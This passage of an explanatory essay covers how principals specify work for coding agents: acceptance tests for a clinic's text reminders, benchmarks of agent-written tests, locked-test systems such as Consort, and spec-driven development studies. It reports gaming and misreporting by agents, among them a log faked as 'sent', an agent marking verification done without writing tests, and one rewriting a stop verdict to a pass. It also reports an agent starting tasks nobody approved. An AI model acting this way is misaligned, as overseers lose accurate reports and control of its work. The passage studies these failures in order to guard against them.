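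That is 2.5% of the Lovable apps, but many of the others may hold nothing worth protecting, so the risk is probably higher for an app that holds patient records. Neither figure comes with a comparison to small handwritten programs, some of which must leak too.

The figures also don't show how many of these apps began as prototypes. The medical practice seems to have meant its system for real use from the start. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, by Moss, Drew-Lopez and Edeokoh, describes a clearer example of attempted promotion, in which their team at the consultancy Thoughtworks was asked to scale up a vibe-coded prototype. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that its sources mention prototyping more often than production use and don't cover when to promote a prototype.

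### One hour at the clinic

Suppose the manager spends an hour with the agent and a receptionist, using the ten invented patients. The table lists three things they might notice and what each should become.

| What they noticed | Requirement for the real program | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A mother of three would get three texts | Send one text that lists all her children's appointments | Three invented children with one phone number produce one text |
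| "Your appointment is confirmed" sounds as if nobody can cancel | Use the wording the manager chose, with the clinic's phone number | The text matches the approved wording |
| Some patients have no mobile number | Give the receptionists a list of people to phone | An invented patient without a number appears on the list |

Much would still be undiscovered after the hour. An agent would probably meet the first requirement by sending one text per phone number. This is right for the mother, but if two adults share a phone, each could learn about the other's appointment. The invented patients included a family but no adults who share a phone, so this problem would not come up. It would also still be unclear how the texting service handles 500 messages and what real patients do when they get one.

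The manager should carry over the requirements, the tests, the approved wording and a list of these open questions, but not the code, because the agent made many choices in it that nobody examined. For example, the agent may have given every visitor full access to the records, which was harmless when the only visitor was the manager and the records were fictional.

Leaving the prototype unable to send texts or read the real appointment system also makes it harder to promote to production. Someone would have to build those connections before the clinic could use it, which would be a good time to check what else is missing.

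### Whether an agent can harden it instead

A capable agent might add the missing protections to the prototype, so nobody needs to discard it. The idea is older than coding agents. safnet's *Mythical Man-Month* (2011) objects that Brooks overlooked refactoring, in which programmers get something working and then clean it up. It suggests that refactoring was harder before programmers could recompile every few minutes.

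The reply is partly right. The agents that converted Bun to another language could surely add access rules to a small clinic's database, and in the Swiss case that might have been a short job if anyone had known to ask for it. But the agent has to be told what is missing, and a prototype that works in every demonstration doesn't show what those things are. Someone has to write down who may see which records, how many text messages the program must handle, and what it should do when the texting service fails.

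Once that list exists, an agent can use it to harden the old code or to build afresh. An agent good enough for the first is usually good enough for the second, and the rebuild no longer takes months. The better choice is then the one that people can check more easily. Hardening means a series of repairs, and Brooks estimated in 1975 that each repair had a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another fault. If each repair creates *q* new faults on average, removing *N* faults takes about

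*N*/(1 − *q*)

repairs. Twelve gaps would need 15 repairs at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one, provided that somebody notices every new fault. Brooks was writing about people maintaining large programs, and an agent may do better on a small one. But agents also tend to tangle code as they extend it, and a new build starts without the prototype's accidental choices.

Hardening makes more sense when the prototype already has a suitable structure and good tests, or when it is large enough that a rebuild would lose behaviour people rely on. Brooks accepted that a team could discard its first system piece by piece. The clinic could keep the screen the receptionists liked and replace everything that touches patient data.

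Either method can give the manager the second careful look at the problem that Berry and Wing valued, if the manager goes through the list before the agent starts rather than just asking the agent to "make it production-ready".

Whichever the manager chooses, the work has to be done before the system handles real data. Hardening the Swiss system would have secured the database, but it could not have recalled any recordings already sent to the two AI services.

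## Acceptance tests written before each increment

After an hour with the prototype, the clinic's manager had a short list of requirements with a test beside each one. Agreeing on the tests before the agent builds each increment is a compromise between up-front specification and iterative discovery. The manager decides what the next increment must do, in a form a computer can check, and leaves later increments open.

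Engineers call this practice acceptance-test-driven development (ATDD) or behaviour-driven development (BDD). The principal, a builder and a tester talk through a few concrete examples of what the increment should do. Someone turns the examples into automated tests, which fail at first because the increment doesn't exist yet. The builder works until they pass, and the team reruns them after every later change to catch regressions. According to *Chapter 3. Living documentation*, from Gojko Adzic's book on the practice, ATDD focuses more on the tests and BDD more on the understanding people gain from agreeing on the examples.

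### Fit, Given-When-Then and specification by example

Ward Cunningham created Fit, the Framework for Integrated Test, so that customers in Extreme Programming could specify their acceptance tests without programming. They write examples in Word or Excel, according to Shore (2005), in *Fit*, and programmers automate them. Windley (2003), in *Ward Cunningham and Brian Ingerson*, describes how a piece of code called a fixture reads the rows and columns of a table, after which Fit runs the software and reports success or failure. The clinic's rule about who gets a reminder would need four rows:

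| Appointment | Patient has opted out | Text? |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | No | Yes |
| Going ahead | Yes | No |
| Cancelled | No | No |
| Cancelled | Yes | No |

Tables suit rules like this one but are awkward for sequences of events. The format that largely replaced them came from Dan North, who was teaching test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes a small test before writing the code it checks. Learners kept asking what to test and what to call their tests. North found that these questions became easier when people described "behaviour" instead of "tests" and named each test with a sentence about what the code should do. In late 2004 the business analyst Chris Matts remarked that this was just like analysis, and the two applied it to requirements.

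North's March 2006 article describes a scenario with three parts: *given* some context, *when* an event occurs, *then* check the outcomes. In one example, a customer with money in the account asks a cash machine for cash. The machine must debit the account, dispense the cash and return the card, so it would fail if it recorded the withdrawal but dispensed nothing.

Adzic then collected case studies of teams that worked from examples. Chapter 2 of the resulting book, *Specification by Example*, is titled "Key process patterns" and lists seven steps. The teams start from a business goal, specify the work together, illustrate it with examples and refine those examples. They then automate the checks without changing the specification, run them often and keep them as documentation.

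### A scenario for the reminders

The clinic's main scenario could read:

```
Scenario: Only patients who should get a reminder get one
  Given ten invented patients, each with one appointment tomorrow
  And two of those appointments are cancelled
  And one of the other eight patients has opted out of texts
  When the program runs at ten o'clock this morning
  Then the phone network reports one text delivered
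       to each of the seven remaining patients
  And it reports no text to the other three
```

The test determines the outcome from the phone network's delivery receipts, which show that a message reached a phone. An earlier version counted the lines marked "sent" in the program's own log. The table compares the two checks on four versions of the program.

| What the program does | Lines marked "sent" | Texts delivered | Log check | Receipt check |
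|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the right seven patients | 7 | 7 | Passes | Passes |
| Writes "sent" and contacts nobody | 7 | 0 | Passes | Fails |
| Ignores cancellations | 9 | 9 | Fails | Fails |
| Texts the first seven on the list, cancelled or not | 7 | 7 | Passes | Fails |

The last version fails because the scenario specifies who should get a text as well as how many. Counting receipts alone would not have caught the failure.

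The test must get the receipts directly from the texting service. If the test instead reads them from a file the program writes, the agent can fake that file as easily as the log. The invented patients also need real phone numbers that belong to the clinic. A good program will sometimes fail the test because a phone is switched off, and a receipt doesn't show whether the message was well worded.

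When this scenario fails, the manager may not know which rule the agent broke, so the cancelled and opted-out cases deserve scenarios of their own. "Given a cancelled appointment, no text arrives" is a poor one, because a program that never texts anyone passes it. Each case needs a second patient who should get a text:

```
Scenario: A cancelled appointment
  Given Ana's appointment tomorrow is cancelled and Ben's is not
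  When the program runs
  Then the network reports a text to Ben and none to Ana

Scenario: A patient who has opted out
  Given Ana and Ben both have appointments tomorrow
  And Ana has opted out of texts
  When the program runs
  Then the network reports a text to Ben and none to Ana
```

Writing examples also raises questions, such as what should happen if Ana has two appointments tomorrow and has cancelled only one. A program that skips every patient with a cancellation would pass all three scenarios above but leave Ana without a reminder for the other one.

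A mistake can also go unnoticed in the step definitions, the code that connects each of these sentences to the program so that a computer can run them. If the code behind "the phone network reports" actually counts log entries, the manager will read the same reassuring sentence and see the same pass. Agents can write some of this code, though a scenario that runs may still check the wrong thing. Alcântara Júnior, Costa and Montandon (2026), in *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development*, got 77 of 171 scenarios from open-source projects to run, compared with 22 for the best alternative they tried.

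To test the step definitions without reading them, the manager can disconnect the texting account and run the scenario again. If the scenario still passes, the step definitions aren't checking the receipts.

### What teams report

Most evidence on acceptance tests comes from surveys of people who already like them. Adzic (2020) received 514 responses from followers and mailing lists, 339 of them from people who used examples as acceptance criteria. Of these, 22% said customers almost never had problems with their product and 7% said customers often had serious ones. Of the other respondents, 8% and 14% gave those answers. Respondents rated their own products, and teams that used examples were also more likely to do other kinds of careful testing, so the examples may explain only part of the difference.

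The main drawback of these tests is the work of maintaining them. Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou surveyed 75 practitioners in 2017 for *Maintaining Behaviour Driven Development Specifications*. About two-thirds valued specifications in terms that end users could understand, and 52% valued being able to run them. But 61% said that duplicated scenarios could make a specification hard to extend or change, and 49% said that the duplicates slowed test runs. Some teams effectively could not change parts of their system because nobody could find and update all the scenarios that described them. An agent could do much of that updating, but somebody would have to check that it had not changed what the scenarios required.

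A more basic problem is that business people often don't take part. In Adzic's survey, 40% of respondents said business people actively helped to define the examples, and 26% said they mostly didn't care about them. James Shore, who once coordinated the Fit project, stopped recommending such tools for this reason. In *The Problems With Acceptance Testing*, Shore writes that customers were not interested in writing examples and often didn't understand or trust those that others wrote. Testers usually took over the work, and the tests were slow and broke easily. Shore still asks customers for examples of complicated rules, but lets programmers decide whether to automate them. Customers then review the finished piece with a programmer and ask for changes.

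Adzic (2010) replied that customers need not write anything. Adzic had persuaded them to join workshops to discuss examples, which others later turned into tests. Both sides want the customer's examples and neither expects the customer to write tests, so they differ mainly on whether the automated tests are worth maintaining. Coding agents strengthen the case for maintaining them, because agents can write and update tests quickly, and because a principal who sees twelve increments a day cannot review each one with the builder.

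These surveys are not evidence about unit-level TDD, the practice North was teaching, in which a programmer writes a test of one small piece of code to record what the programmer intends. A study of TDD can show whether writing tests first reduces bugs or takes longer, but every unit test can pass while the program follows the wrong rule about opt-outs. Teams can use both unit tests and acceptance tests. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) describes an approach in which business scenarios serve as acceptance tests and technical scenarios as unit tests.

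### When one agent writes the specification, the tests and the code

Suppose the clinic's receptionists tick a box in a patient's record when the patient doesn't want texts. The agent assumes patients opt out by replying STOP. It writes that into the specification, tests it with an invented patient who replies STOP, and builds a program that handles the reply. Every test passes, but the program still texts patients whose box is ticked. More tests by the same agent would probably repeat the assumption. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns of this kind of drift when agents produce the scenarios, the step definitions and the code.

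Tests can also protect work that nobody requested. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated removing unneeded pieces from 6,724 code changes made by agents, using the agents' own tests to decide which pieces could be removed. Those tests blocked the removal of 617 of the 2,717 unneeded pieces.

Even when an agent understands the specification, it may test it weakly. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for complete test suites. The agents did not see the programs. To measure the suites, the researchers made an average of 74 "mutants" of each program, copies that each break one requirement. For the clinic, one mutant might text patients who have opted out. A test "kills" a mutant if it fails when run on it, and

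mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants.

Only valid tests count, meaning tests that the correct program passes. Otherwise a test that failed every program would earn a perfect score. The researchers also asked the agents to build programs from the same specifications, and ran the reference tests on those programs.

| Agent's model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests its own programs passed |
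|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents were much better at building the programs than at testing them. Most of their tests were correct, but the tests left out too much. For example, the specification required a search command to accept several files, and one mutant ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one and missed it. Letting Sol run the correct program raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear requirements were not the main cause of the missed faults. The faulty SQL database in *SpecBench* also passed its visible tests because they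 left out combinations.

The benchmark on which Claude scored 55.5% has no human comparison, so the score does not show that Claude tests worse than people do. Its mutants are also unusually hard to catch, because the researchers refined them until 73% failed exactly one reference test. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, compared Claude's tests with mostly human-written ones and found Claude's no weaker. Claude's tests came from a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written over several weeks, and the others came from two established projects, Django and pandas. When Leith undid the code change that each test accompanied, 96.6% of Claude's tests failed as they should, against 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for pandas. Claude's whole test suite killed 58.8% of mutants, and the suite for part of Django killed 58.3%. Leith adds that mutation scores have no established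 absolute scale, so they are better for ranking test suites than for judging one alone.

Leith's method measures whether a test fails when the code changes, which is what a team needs to catch regressions. It cannot reveal a shared misunderstanding. The test in which the patient replies STOP would fail if someone removed the code for STOP, so it would be rated effective.

Undoing the change is still a useful check on any new test. Ververs and colleagues quote Willison's instruction that a test "should fail if you revert the implementation". *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' repairs to slow code and found that the tests added with most merged repairs also passed on the unrepaired code. Only one repair in nine included a test of speed. Repairs of this kind usually leave the program's output unchanged, which probably explains why the result is so much worse than Leith's. A team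 that writes the test before the increment can see it fail first, without having to undo anything.

### Locked tests and separate roles

An agent told to write tests first may still skip that step or weaken a test it can't pass. Kevin Hartman of the software company Databricks built a system to prevent this. Hartman (2026) argues in *Introducing Consort* that written rules are not enough because an agent can ignore them, so the controls should be code that the agent cannot edit.

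In Consort, an ordinary program decides which step comes next. Agents draft a specification and a list of tests, and a person approves both before building starts. One agent then handles the tests and another writes the code, and the two share no memory. The tests stay locked while the agents work on each piece, and the system flags any attempt to delete or weaken one. The system records success only when the tests pass on a fresh temporary copy of the real database, whatever the agent reports. People also approve the plan, each finished piece and the release.

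Locking the tests should stop the crudest cheating, but having separate agents write the specification, tests and code protects less well against misunderstandings. If the first agent wrongly specifies that patients opt out by replying STOP, the agents that write the tests and the code will both repeat the mistake. Only the person who approves the specification can catch it. Using different models would help a little. When Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of mutants killed rose from 54% for Claude alone to 59%.

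Consort's real database wouldn't expose the clinic's false log either. If the program stores its "sent" lines there, they will be present even if no message was sent. The test would still need to check for a delivery receipt.

Hartman has not yet shown that Consort produces better software. The paper describes a planned experiment that would give the same model the same features to build under Consort and its competitors, then count regressions, weakened tests and maintenance problems. Hartman acknowledges the conflict of interest in testing one's own system and wants outsiders to run the study. The approvals also take the principal's time, and Hartman considers the system too heavy for a throwaway prototype.

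### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Even sound tests cover only part of what people mean by good work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 agent-written patches (proposed code changes). Nearly all the patches had passed the automated tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

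Maintainers would have refused roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the reviews. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the same projects had merged years earlier. Some of the agents' patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed faults in the program's behavior as well as in its style.

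Human contributors normally respond to comments, but the agents had only one attempt and could not. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The study is therefore better evidence of how much to trust a passed test than of what agents can do with feedback.

Maintainers can put more of their standards into the test. For FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, more than 20 maintainers defined in advance what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that grading combines held-out tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, including project conventions, and that failing one essential criterion gives a score of zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These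 are weighted scores, not the share of patches that maintainers would accept. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the first version. Few principals could spend that long on an increment that an agent builds in ten minutes.

Good work can also fail a long list of criteria. OpenAI warns that the tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. The clinic's tests should specify which phones receive a text and let the agent decide how the program selects them.

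### What the manager should write or approve

The manager doesn't have to write the scenarios, but does have to decide what should happen in them. The work could be divided like this:

| Part | Who can draft it | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of who gets a text and who doesn't | The agent, from the clinic's records | Corrects them and adds missing cases |
| Evidence that counts as success | The agent can suggest options | Chooses the delivery receipt |
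| Step definitions | A second agent or a programmer | Disconnects the texting account and sees the test fail |
| Unit tests | The agent that builds the program | Nothing |
| Changes to an approved scenario | Any agent | Approves or refuses each one |

The examples should use the clinic's own records where possible. If the agent's draft included a sample record, the manager might notice the ticked box and ask why the program ignores it. The manager could also withhold one or two examples so that the agent can't tailor the program to them.

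Approving three examples for each of twelve increments, at three minutes per example, would take 108 minutes of the manager's two hours a day. It makes sense to reserve this approval step for increments that contact patients, charge them or expose their records, and to judge a new screen layout by looking at it. The manager doesn't have to revisit an approved scenario until it fails or has to change. Approved scenarios also link each requirement to a test, which is mandatory under some safety standards.

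North lists three reasons a scenario might fail: someone introduced a bug, the behaviour moved to another part of the program, or the requirement changed. If the requirement changed, the right response is to delete the scenario. For example, a scenario that expects three texts to a mother with three children booked has to be deleted once the manager decides to send her only one. An agent could make the same edit just because the program keeps failing the scenario, so every deletion should need the manager's approval.

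## Written specifications for coding agents

An approved scenario covers one increment, but some developers want a written specification to guide everything an agent builds. In spec-driven development, someone writes a specification, usually with an agent's help, and a coding agent then builds from it. The practice barely existed before 2025, but in July 2026 Agarwal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, found specification files in 73,030 public repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub. Three widely used tools are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec.

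### From a request to code

The tools prescribe roughly the same five steps. For the clinic's reminders, they would look like this:

1. Specification: the agent turns the manager's request into requirements with acceptance criteria, and the manager corrects them.
2. Design: the agent works out how to build the program, for example by reading the appointment system's noon export.
3. Task list: the agent divides the design into small jobs.
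4. Build: the agent does the jobs in order.
5. Check: the agent or the manager compares the result with the specification.

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried several of these tools. Kiro wrote the requirements as user stories with Given-When-Then criteria, and labelled each job with the numbers of the requirements behind it. Spec Kit began with a "constitution", a file of rules for every change. Agarwal and colleagues compared the tools' documentation, and the main differences are these:

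| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of a specification | One change | One feature | One change, plus a lasting specification for each feature |
| Place for technical detail | Plan file | Design file | Design file |
| Human approval | The user starts each step | Between phases | None required |
| After the build | The team decides whether to update it | The team updates it | The tool merges the change into the lasting specification and archives it |
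| Final check | On request | Optional tests based on the requirements | On request |

GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* describes written specifications for coding agents as "executable". The term is an overstatement, because the specifications are ordinary prose, which an agent has to interpret before anything can run.

### How long the specification lives

Böckeler distinguishes three levels of specification use, based on how long people keep the specification and how closely the code must follow it.

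- In **spec-first** work, the original specification has done its job and may be gone. The manager asks for the change, perhaps with a new specification.
- In **spec-anchored** work, the clinic has kept the specification and updates it along with the code.
- In **spec-as-source** work, the manager edits only the specification, and the agent generates the code again.

The last level would keep the specification and the code consistent if the agent interpreted the text the same way each time. Böckeler tried it with the tool Tessl and got different code from the same specification. More detailed wording made the results more repeatable, but also brought back the old difficulty of writing a complete and unambiguous specification. A clinic that regenerated its program to change the closing time might therefore change something else by accident.

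Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, notes that carmakers already work this way. Their engineers model engine controls in a program called Simulink, and a certified generator produces code that nobody edits by hand. Coding agents have no such certification. Piskala recommends the middle level for most long-lived systems, with tests that fail when the code departs from the specification. He also warns that specifying too early can hinder people who don't yet know what they are building.

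### The waterfall charge

In *Spec-Driven Development*, Zaninotto describes writing specifications for coding agents as a return to the waterfall model. In one example, Spec Kit produced eight files with 1,300 lines of text for a developer who wanted a time-tracking app to display the current date. Similarly, Böckeler found that Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Zaninotto also complains that developers end up reviewing code twice, because the design documents already contain some of it. Even with a specification, agents may not follow instructions. In another example, an agent marked the task "verify implementation" as done without writing any unit tests.

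Zaninotto prefers short requests followed by corrections. The developer picks the riskiest assumption about the product, builds the simplest experiment that could test it, and repeats. Zaninotto used Claude Code to build a 3D sculpting tool this way in about ten hours, with no specification and often vague instructions. Some instructions led to dead ends, which didn't matter because trying again took so little work. The loose brief succeeded under favourable conditions, since Zaninotto was both the developer and the principal and could see most mistakes on the screen.

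Defenders of spec-driven development reply that teams keep revising the specification as they build, whereas waterfall teams finish it first. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, writes that teams probably shouldn't develop the whole specification at the start, and that they should iterate on the specification instead of the implementation. Brooker works at Amazon Web Services, which makes Kiro. Atomic Object's *Spec-Driven Development Is Not Waterfall* makes the same distinction and describes waterfall documents as gates that a team approves and then freezes.

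The defenders are right that if an agent drafts a specification in minutes and it covers one change, the work resembles a series of small increments more than one long requirements phase. But each increment's requirements still come before its code, much as DOD-STD-2167 required, and some tools have gates. Kiro, for example, prompts the user for approval between phases.

Brooker's main argument for specifications is that they let agents work alone for long periods, which Brooker says brings the largest gains. This also creates a problem for the defence, because if the clinic's agent works alone for two days, the manager sees nothing in that time that might change the requirements. Revising the specification can't make up for this unless somebody also tries the product. Brooker does expect teams to learn from users, so the disagreement with Zaninotto is partly about how much an agent should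 build before someone looks at the product again.

### What practitioners do

Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence on how people use these tools. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such a tool, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 repositories that had at least ten stars, a recognised open-source licence and at least ten commits (saved changes) involving specifications. Of these, 253 came from the 73,030 and 13 from a separate search for Kiro's files. OpenSpec and Spec Kit produced 89% of the files in the sample, so the results provide little evidence about other tools.

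Tool makers mostly wanted a specification to cover what to build and leave out how to build it, but users often included both. From an AI model's judgments of 1,000 documents, the researchers estimated that 77.6% of specifications contained implementation detail. Users said they added it for complex tasks and to supply facts the agent could not infer, such as a company's internal conventions. Some of it may also be there because requirements and architecture develop together, as Nuseibeh argued.

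Practitioners usually skipped specifications for small tasks, bugs and urgent fixes, and about 82% of the files described new features. Many users of these tools would not have written a specification for the critics' two examples of excess, the date display and the small bug.

Agents drafted most of the specifications, and people often didn't read them closely. Ten of the 13 tool users read them only in part or left the review mainly to other agents. People who read everything typically worked in organisations where several colleagues reviewed specifications together. In the repositories, 98.3% of the files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. The repositories show little human review, though colleagues may have discussed the documents elsewhere.

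Reading only part of a specification would matter less if agents wrote excellent ones. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested 23 agents on designing specifications for real software, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. More than a third of the benchmark's criteria were not met by any agent. The manager therefore still has good reason to read what the clinic's agent proposes. The median Spec Kit specification had 1,286 words, which takes about six minutes to read. Much of the text that Zaninotto and Böckeler found exhausting was in the accompanying plans and other files, which a manager could leave to a programmer or a second agent.

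The repositories also offer a partial test of the claim that teams keep revising their specifications. About half of OpenSpec's lasting specifications had changed at least once (47% had only one recorded commit, and 30% had three or more), in projects that the researchers had selected for their continued use of specifications. Across all the files, 81.5% had only one commit, but most of OpenSpec's files are archived records of finished changes, which nobody needs to revise. Teams probably revised their specifications more often than these figures show, because the researchers could not follow a file's history after someone moved or renamed it. A single commit also doesn't prove neglect, since the feature may not have changed.

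Eighteen of the 21 people interviewed said specifications made agents more reliable. They could not separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same months, and one concluded that better models largely explained the gain. Some teams also gained a shared understanding when product owners and developers read the same document. Developers working only with other developers noticed less benefit.

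The same people said that planning took more effort, which some thought they made up for through less rework. One team on Reddit compared the practice with direct prompting and reported that the practice used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. A team also wrote, after months of use, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". These accounts come from volunteers and from people who post about their tools, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

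### Drift and decay

Code can differ from its specification for two reasons. Suppose the clinic's specification requires the program to stop texting at six. Implementation drift occurs if the agent builds a program that texts until eight, which makes the code wrong. Specification decay occurs if the manager later extends the hours to eight and the agent changes only the code, which leaves the specification wrong. An automated comparison can find the mismatch, but it is the same in both cases, so someone who knows what the clinic decided must say whether to correct the code or the specification.

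Outdated specifications can also cause new mistakes, because agents read them. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex. When an instruction file no longer matched the code and nobody told the agent which to believe, the agent followed the outdated file in 90.1% of its choices. An agent working on the clinic's reminders months later could restore the six o'clock limit, thinking it was fixing a fault.

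The way people write specifications makes them more likely to go out of date. Three-quarters of the specifications with implementation detail named particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions, which can change while the program's behaviour stays the same. People also tend to skip the specification for quick fixes, even though a quick fix can change behaviour that several older specifications describe. Parnas and Clements wanted a team to correct every document that a change affected, which requires someone to find all of those documents first.

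Agents can do some of the checking. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents built automatic checks from 291 written requirements. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detection rate, 81.8%, but a false-alarm rate of 23.0%. At that rate, checking 40 requirements that the program already meets would produce about nine false alarms to investigate. One toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues that a command for verifying code against its specification worked about half the time.

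Agarwal and colleagues advise keeping lasting requirements separate from technical notes that apply to a single change. The clinic might keep a requirements document with the sending hours and the opt-out rule, each linked to an acceptance test, and leave the choice of database in the design file.

### Fourteen rounds on the text

Iterating on a specification can involve much more than a manager correcting a draft. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change to a coding tool with 717,725 lines of code. Closing a window in the tool used to stop the AI request running inside it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue and the window to reopen as if it had never been closed. Much of the existing code relied on the window staying open.

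The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a specification for changes to 110 files. It then checked the specification against the existing code in 14 separate sessions, averaging 35 minutes each. These sessions produced about 85 corrections and increased the number of affected files to 160. Abenhaïm had lost the records for five sessions and assumed five corrections in each, so 25 of the 85 are estimates.

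The corrections stopped abruptly, with 11, 7, 9 and 8 in rounds 10 to 13 and none in round 14. Abenhaïm then froze the specification and had the agent write the code. Another 17 rounds of comparing the code with the frozen text led to 116 corrections, ending after two rounds in a row with none. The project took three days and $2,430 of computing. Nobody reviewed the code or ran the program by hand before the end, and Abenhaïm observed no bugs in the first trial or about thirty later sessions.

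This is a counterexample to Zaninotto's view that specifications are mostly unusable for large existing programs. Rereading the text revealed dependencies that the first draft had missed, while each omission could still be fixed by editing a paragraph. It did not reveal all of them, because the finished change affected 189 files.

Each of the 14 rounds compared the specification with the code, so the rounds could reveal technical constraints and contradictions, but not what people would want once they used the new feature. Abenhaïm already knew the main requirement from living with the problem, but still changed one decision about the interface after release.

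The case includes no comparison with another method, and Abenhaïm designed the agent, ran the project and reported the result. Abenhaïm has published the session logs but not the code.

### A workflow with approval gates

Abdo and Brom studied a more controlled process. Their workflow has six stages, from a record of the main decision to an archive. The user must approve each document before the next stage begins, and a reviewing agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects. During the build, a main agent assigns tasks to other agents, which may change only the files listed in their tasks. After each group of tasks, the main agent checks whether any other files have changed and is supposed to stop if they have.

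The study examined the records of nine pieces of work in seven projects. Five produced books, research material or a paper instead of software. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks, and two of the nine were still running when the study ended.

The reviewing agent seemed useful at the start. In its first review of each document, it reported a problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. It often flagged technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Nobody checked how many of these problems were real, but they are the kind that a careful reader can fix before any code exists.

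The control over building was less dependable. The main agent recorded unlisted changes in 11 of 247 checks, and the check stopped the work in only four of those cases. Many of the alarms were harmless, since six of the 11 came from a program that synchronised files with cloud storage. In one of the more worrying cases, the main agent recorded a stop, then ran a script seconds later to change the verdict to a pass. The original verdict survived because the script altered the wrong line.

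Approval also failed once because of a misunderstanding. The main agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, treated an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to an approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and started them within two minutes. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement.

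The people in the same project did not keep to the process either. The specification allowed changes only through planned tasks, yet the authors edited the chapters themselves while agents were working on them. They also asked for changes partway through a build, which the workflow had no procedure for accepting. Any process that expects people to learn from the work needs such a procedure. For example, the clinic's manager could add a requirement at any time, and the agent would amend the specification and ask for approval before building it.

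Almost all of these controls were instructions to the same agent they were supposed to restrain. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, as in Hartman's Consort, but they did not test this. They also did not run the same work without the controls, so the study can't show how many mistakes the workflow prevented. They designed the workflow and were its only users, and an AI agent did much of the analysis.

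### Comparisons with direct prompting

Controlled comparisons are scarce, and the closest one found almost no difference in quality. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) gave agents 32 feature requests for five existing projects. In one condition the agent started building immediately, and in another it first wrote Spec Kit's specification, plan and task list. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 5.

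| | Direct build | Full Spec Kit workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| Projects with the higher score | 2 | 3 |
| Average time of completed runs | 14.4 minutes | 24.0 minutes |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the two conditions had different time limits and the averages may cover different tasks. The scores are also uncertain. Adding checks against the existing code raised the Spec Kit score by 0.15, to 3.66, but when people compared a few of the results with ordinary Spec Kit results, they cast 19 votes for the ordinary version, 8 for the version with checks and 33 for a tie. If people don't share the AI judge's preference at a gap of 0.15, a gap of 0.05 means very little.

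The experiment also approved every plan automatically, so no principal could notice a wrong assumption. It therefore tested whether an agent builds better after writing documents for itself, and found hardly any improvement.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, tested the effect of giving an agent a good specification written by someone else. Smékal wrote requests for five repairs to real software, each in 12 versions, most of them based on Spec Kit's template. Kimi K3 attempted every version 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. Reducing the full specification to a bare user story had no clear effect on the success rate but raised the cost of a run by 29.7%.

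Most parts of the template made little difference. Removing the Given-When-Then scenarios increased the number of steps by about 7%, whereas removing the edge cases, assumptions or success criteria did not increase it. At low reasoning effort, the cheapest request for four of the five repairs was the output of the failed tests, excluding a version that revealed the fix. Concrete examples of correct behaviour seem to have helped the agent more than the surrounding prose.

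These savings are consistent with the other team's use of two to three times as many tokens, because Smékal measured only the repair, while that team's total included planning. Smékal's tasks were also too easy to show much effect on success, since agents completed at least 98% of runs on four of them. A loose brief for a whole new program leaves far more room for misunderstanding than a bug report does.

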